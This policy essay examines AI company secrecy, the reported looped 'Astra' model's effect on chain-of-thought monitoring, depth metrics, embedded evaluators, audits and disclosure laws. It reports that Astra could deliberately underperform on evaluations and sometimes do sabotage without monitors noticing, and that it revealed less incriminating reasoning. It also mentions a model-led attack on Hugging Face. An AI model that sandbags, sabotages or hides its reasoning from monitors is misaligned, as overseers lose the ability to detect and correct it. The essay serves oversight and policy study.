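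*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* goes further and proposes giving competitors access to one another's internal models. OpenAI had not released the model that led the July attack on Hugging Face. The essay argues that safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found problems that OpenAI missed if they had been able to test the model. That is a guess, but METR and Redwood Research examined the incident only after the damage was done.

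A company can also call a fact confidential because it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether that is the reason. The blood-testing company Theranos cited trade secrets for years when it declined to explain its machines. Journalists later found that it was running most of its tests on other companies' equipment. No frontier AI company is known to have hidden anything comparable, but trade secrecy would make it hard to find out if one had.

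### The technique behind Astra

A test of these worries came in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model's performance. The technique is known as recurrent depth, or a looped transformer.

An ordinary transformer runs its calculations once through a stack of layers and then writes a token. A reasoning model continues from the text it has already written, so long reasoning has to pass through text that people and monitoring software can read. A looped transformer runs its calculations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, and the extra passes leave no text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

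Companies read chains of thought to catch agents doing things they shouldn't, and investigators used them to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) called this opportunity fragile and asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, also advises developers to prefer designs that need text for long reasoning, all else being equal, until other methods of inspection are as good.

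The danger depends on how much a model can work out between one piece of text and the next. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this as "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and context length is how many tokens the model can take in at once. A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context length of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 17 + 17), or 9,000. Looping through all the layers twice would raise that to 18,000, slightly above the 17,000 that Redwood gives as the maximum for open models that reason in text. If the model passed hidden numbers forward for 1,000 steps without writing any text, its depth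 would reach 9 million. The change is therefore modest for a few loops but would be drastic for hundreds.

### OpenAI's answer

Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability". Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who still worked at OpenAI, made similar statements. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis written the day after the report, says these statements calmed the worst fears.

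But outsiders can't turn Pachocki's ratio into a number, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, would be more useful.

Even doubling the depth could matter. The same analysis cites experiments on open models in which having about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without a chain of thought. If loops worked as well as extra layers, twice the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. The analysis also cites an estimate that a model needs six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors, in which case doubling the depth would increase that ability by only about 30%. Both estimates are rough, and loops probably help less than new layers do.

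Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later. Academic work gives some reason to doubt that this would be worthwhile. One small model used up to 64 loops, but larger ones have used two to four. Only OpenAI knows whether that applies to Astra.

OpenAI published test results when it released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

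OpenAI said Astra was nevertheless less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended partly on reading the models' reasoning, though, a model whose reasoning revealed less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

OpenAI and outside researchers disagree about why the model became harder to monitor. Korbak attributed the change to the model's greater intelligence and did not blame changes to its architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models reason better without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, and also after some architectural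 changes. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks greater depth could be a significant part of it. Three months after the first report, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

The case supports part of the argument against secrecy. OpenAI told the public the most important safety fact, that Astra was harder to monitor, without explaining how it had built the model. But outsiders couldn't tell why Astra was harder to monitor or how much worse the next model might be. In Astra's system card, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that the card doesn't define the limit.

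Academics had studied the looped transformer since 2023, so it was hardly secret either. OpenAI's secret was that the method worked in a frontier model, and how the company had made it work. Pachocki reasonably feared that this news would encourage rivals to use more loops. But part of the confusion arose because people heard about the loops before they heard how few calculations the loops added. Publishing the depth first might have prevented that confusion, and would have given rivals little they could use.

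Commercial secrecy may also favour designs that are harder to monitor. Kahn notes that hiding some of a model's reasoning makes the model harder for rivals to distil. But a company can get much of the same protection by showing users only a summary of the chain of thought and keeping the full text for its own monitors.

### Checking a number without seeing the design

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested how companies could disclose the danger while keeping most of their methods secret. They would regularly publish the approximate depth of every model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. That would include prototypes they use only internally, so researchers would hear about a worrying design before a company had built a product around it.

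Redwood suggests giving each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which anyone can calculate. That would avoid the problem with Pachocki's comparison to GPT-4. An outside organisation would verify the figures without having to see the design. It could interview staff, who would also have a way to report false figures to it.

Interviewing staff works only if at least one person who knows the truth is willing to speak, and fewer people know it when a company compartmentalizes its work. A company that falsified its figures might also choose which staff the verifier met. Reading the code would provide much better evidence, but the company would have to trust the verifier with it.

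Depth is also a limited measure, because training can teach a model to write misleading reasoning without changing its depth. Redwood therefore also wants companies to run stress tests, in which they instruct or train a model to misbehave without revealing it in its chain of thought, and to show outside experts the full results. It accepts that this would disclose some intellectual property but thinks the benefit justifies it.

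Some people want companies to publish far more. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball have argued that careful regulation "is simply impossible" if even many experts don't know what companies are building. *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes making almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public immediately, while keeping model weights protected. This is part of a larger plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together and limit competition over computing power. Without such limits, publishing this information would help anyone with enough chips build the same models.

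### How secrecy can make AI safer

The most direct safety argument for secrecy is that a stolen method can help someone who takes fewer precautions. Barnett and Scher, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour an international halt on dangerous AI development until the field can show that it's safe to continue. Governments would enforce the halt partly by controlling specialised chips. A leaked method could undermine that enforcement. If it cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, someone with 1,000 hidden chips could build a model that previously required 10,000.

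Secrecy may also give a leading company time to be careful. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the company can spend three months testing a model and still release it first. If the rival steals a method that halves training costs, the company may lose its lead and no longer have time for those tests before the rival's release. Barnett and Scher also discuss a US government project to build advanced AI first, which would have to maintain its lead and keep the technology from terrorists. They rate the risk of losing control of AI in that scenario as high, because a lead doesn't solve the technical problem of controlling AI.

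A lead helps safety only if the company uses it to improve safety. OpenAI released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor, though it also added monitoring wherever the model used tools for customers, which took significant computing power. Secrecy protects a company's lead whether or not the company is careful, and the company has a financial interest in believing that it is.

Secrecy keeps out academics and legislators much more reliably than spies, because academics and legislators won't break in. Dario Amodei admitted in 2023 that a determined state could steal Anthropic's model weights, and it could probably steal a training method too. A company that keeps its methods secret may therefore lose outside scrutiny while barely delaying a capable spy agency. Secrecy is more useful against criminals and small developers, who are less able to steal.

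Barnett and Scher also describe a scenario in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. The projects' security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see one another's progress. Perfect secrecy would make that arrangement less stable.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some results can do harm as soon as people read them. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said the companies had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

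Publishing a practical attack on encryption in current use would let criminals try it before banks, phone makers and governments could replace the affected systems, which can take years. Delaying publication gives these organisations time, but the companies don't delay all such research. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, one of which described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the US standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Publishing the attack helped other researchers check and improve those standards.

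Keeping a weakness secret may not offer protection for long, because others can find it too. Suppose five other teams each have a 5% chance of finding it in any month. The chance that none of them has found it after six months is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. After two years it is about 0.2%. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She argued for careful disclosure because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

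Secrecy is easier to justify for cryptographic weaknesses than for most training methods. The weaknesses can be fixed, after which the secrecy can end, and the companies told a government that could check the findings and warn the people at risk. Secrecy about a training method has no such endpoint, and a company may tell nobody outside. The cryptography case therefore supports telling a few competent outsiders first, which is also how the new arrangements for evaluators work.

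### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For several years, outside testing mostly meant giving evaluators early access to a model. OpenAI says it has let outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models, starting with GPT-4, to assess a particular ability or risk. Evaluators can learn from this how a model behaves in a test, but not how staff use a more capable model that the company hasn't released, or whether the company follows its own safety rules.

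On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to resident examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

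| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk assessment at four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, raw chains of thought, answers to set questions | Companies could redact non-public information |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Like an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
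| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |

Anthropic's arrangement seems better for finding problems nobody expected. Someone with an employee's access can notice something odd in a document and ask the engineer who wrote it. An assessor with an agreed scope may have to renegotiate that scope before following the same lead. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of combining different methods, since Goodfire may find something inside a model that Apollo's tests of behaviour miss.

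The wording on redaction could matter more than the number of assessors. Nearly everything about how a company trains its models is confidential, so a company allowed to remove confidential information could cut the explanation for a finding and leave only the finding. "Narrow" redactions sound safer, though Anthropic and METR may disagree about what counts as narrow. Delaying a report is useful if it describes a security hole that the company hasn't fixed, but harder to defend if the delay lasts until after the company has released the model it covers.

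Redaction does less damage when an outside evaluator can read the missing passages and tell readers whether they would change the conclusion. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its staff read a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. They also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, though readers still can't see that evidence themselves.

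A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. The staff member couldn't discuss the work even with their manager, and kept what Planned Obsolescence calls "a poker face" when the two met. This secrecy protected Anthropic, but it also meant that nobody else at METR could check the work while it was going on.

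Bank examiners have more power than outside evaluators of AI companies, because they work for the government and a bank can't refuse to let them in. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to host METR, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Six people also can't read everything that thousands of staff and AI agents produce. But they could have settled the main question about Astra, which was whether its design was much deeper than Sol's. An assessor who had seen the design could have told the public the answer without describing the technique.

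### How would a full audit protect secrets?

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system in January 2026. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. Level 2 gives them more non-public information and a view of the whole company, and the proposal recommends it as the near-term goal for leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

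Auditors might see a model's internals, its training process, how the company divides its computing power, and records of decisions. They could also interview staff. The proposal protects this material in three ways:

- Only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive information, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.
- Where even that is too risky, an AI system reads the material and gives auditors a summary or analysis.
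- The public gets a summarised or redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators get the full one.

The first method has long worked elsewhere, with companies showing secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Using an AI summary is riskier, because the auditors have to trust the summariser. If the company supplies the model or chooses which documents it reads, the company could keep the worst ones out of the summary. An auditor could reduce the risk by choosing the model, writing the instructions and checking a random sample of documents in person.

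The proposal would also make findings expire when their assumptions stop being true. METR's early-2026 assessment shows why this is useful. Planned Obsolescence reports that all four companies, including OpenAI, had said they didn't use designs that let models think in "neuralese", meaning internal numbers that people can't read. Six months later OpenAI released Astra, which has a few loops. OpenAI's answer may have been true at the time, and the company might not count those loops as neuralese. Either way, an automatic review after a major design change would have prompted METR to ask again.

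Auditors also have conflicts of interest. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if companies adopt its proposals. The paper warns that companies may shop for friendly auditors. It proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards.

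### What disclosure laws let companies withhold

AI laws mostly don't force companies to publish their methods. They call for safety information but let companies withhold trade secrets or send the details to officials in confidence.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Treatment of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public; state officials for incidents and internal risks | Companies may redact them but must explain why |
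| EU code of practice on general-purpose AI | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | Officials keep them confidential |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | No express exemption, but companies need only give a high-level summary |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report. They may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe and justify each redaction, and they must keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a redaction protected a legitimate secret or hid something embarrassing. But no one checks the redactions routinely, and the law doesn't require an independent audit.

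SB 53 also wouldn't have forced OpenAI to reveal Astra's loops. A company's report on a new model has to summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to describe the model's architecture.

The EU's code requires more disclosure to regulators but less to the public. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a model report describing, at a high level, the model's architecture and training and how they differ from those of the developer's earlier models. Constantin points out that the code also makes the monitorability reporting requested in 2025 part of what developers file with the AI Office. OpenAI has signed the code, so European officials may know more about Astra than the American public does, but EU law requires those officials to protect trade secrets. Signatories publish a summary only if needed to address serious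 risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

This arrangement has the same weakness as a private audit, because the public has to trust that the officials understand what they receive. A hurried reader could accept a description like "a transformer with modified layers" and miss the loops. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions, and under the AI Act it can examine a model itself.

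### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires summaries of training data that cover where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued shortly before the deadline, arguing that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak against its will, and leave it unsure how much detail was enough.

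The first argument has a serious basis in American law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A company that hands over data knowing the government may publish it has a much weaker claim. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), cigarette makers could show exactly which recipes they would lose under a Massachusetts law that could have made public each brand's ingredients, and a federal appeals court struck down the law.

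xAI could not. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its datasets too vaguely to set them apart from its competitors'. The decision was preliminary and did not finally settle whether the law is valid. It still shows the difficulty of using secrecy against a disclosure law, because a company has to reveal enough about the secret, at least to the judge, to prove that it has one.

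The law also requires little detail. A company can name broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed books, without disclosing their proportions or the filters it used, which are the details a rival would most want. This vagueness makes the summaries less useful for judging a model's risks.

### How much do the companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, compares what developers tell the public. Its third edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The questions cover how a company built its main model (including the data, labour and computing power), the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it after release. Companies could submit their own information, and the researchers gathered it for those that didn't.

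| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The average score of the companies in each edition fell from 58 to 40. Some of the drop comes from changes to the questions and the list of companies, so it doesn't mean that companies cut what they publish by a third. The developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, though IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models.

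A high score on the index doesn't mean a company's models are safe, and DeepSeek scores only 32 even though it publishes its weights. The index measures what a company discloses publicly, so letting METR read confidential files would hardly raise the company's score. Anthropic could therefore allow much closer scrutiny than it did in 2025 and still look almost as secretive to the public.
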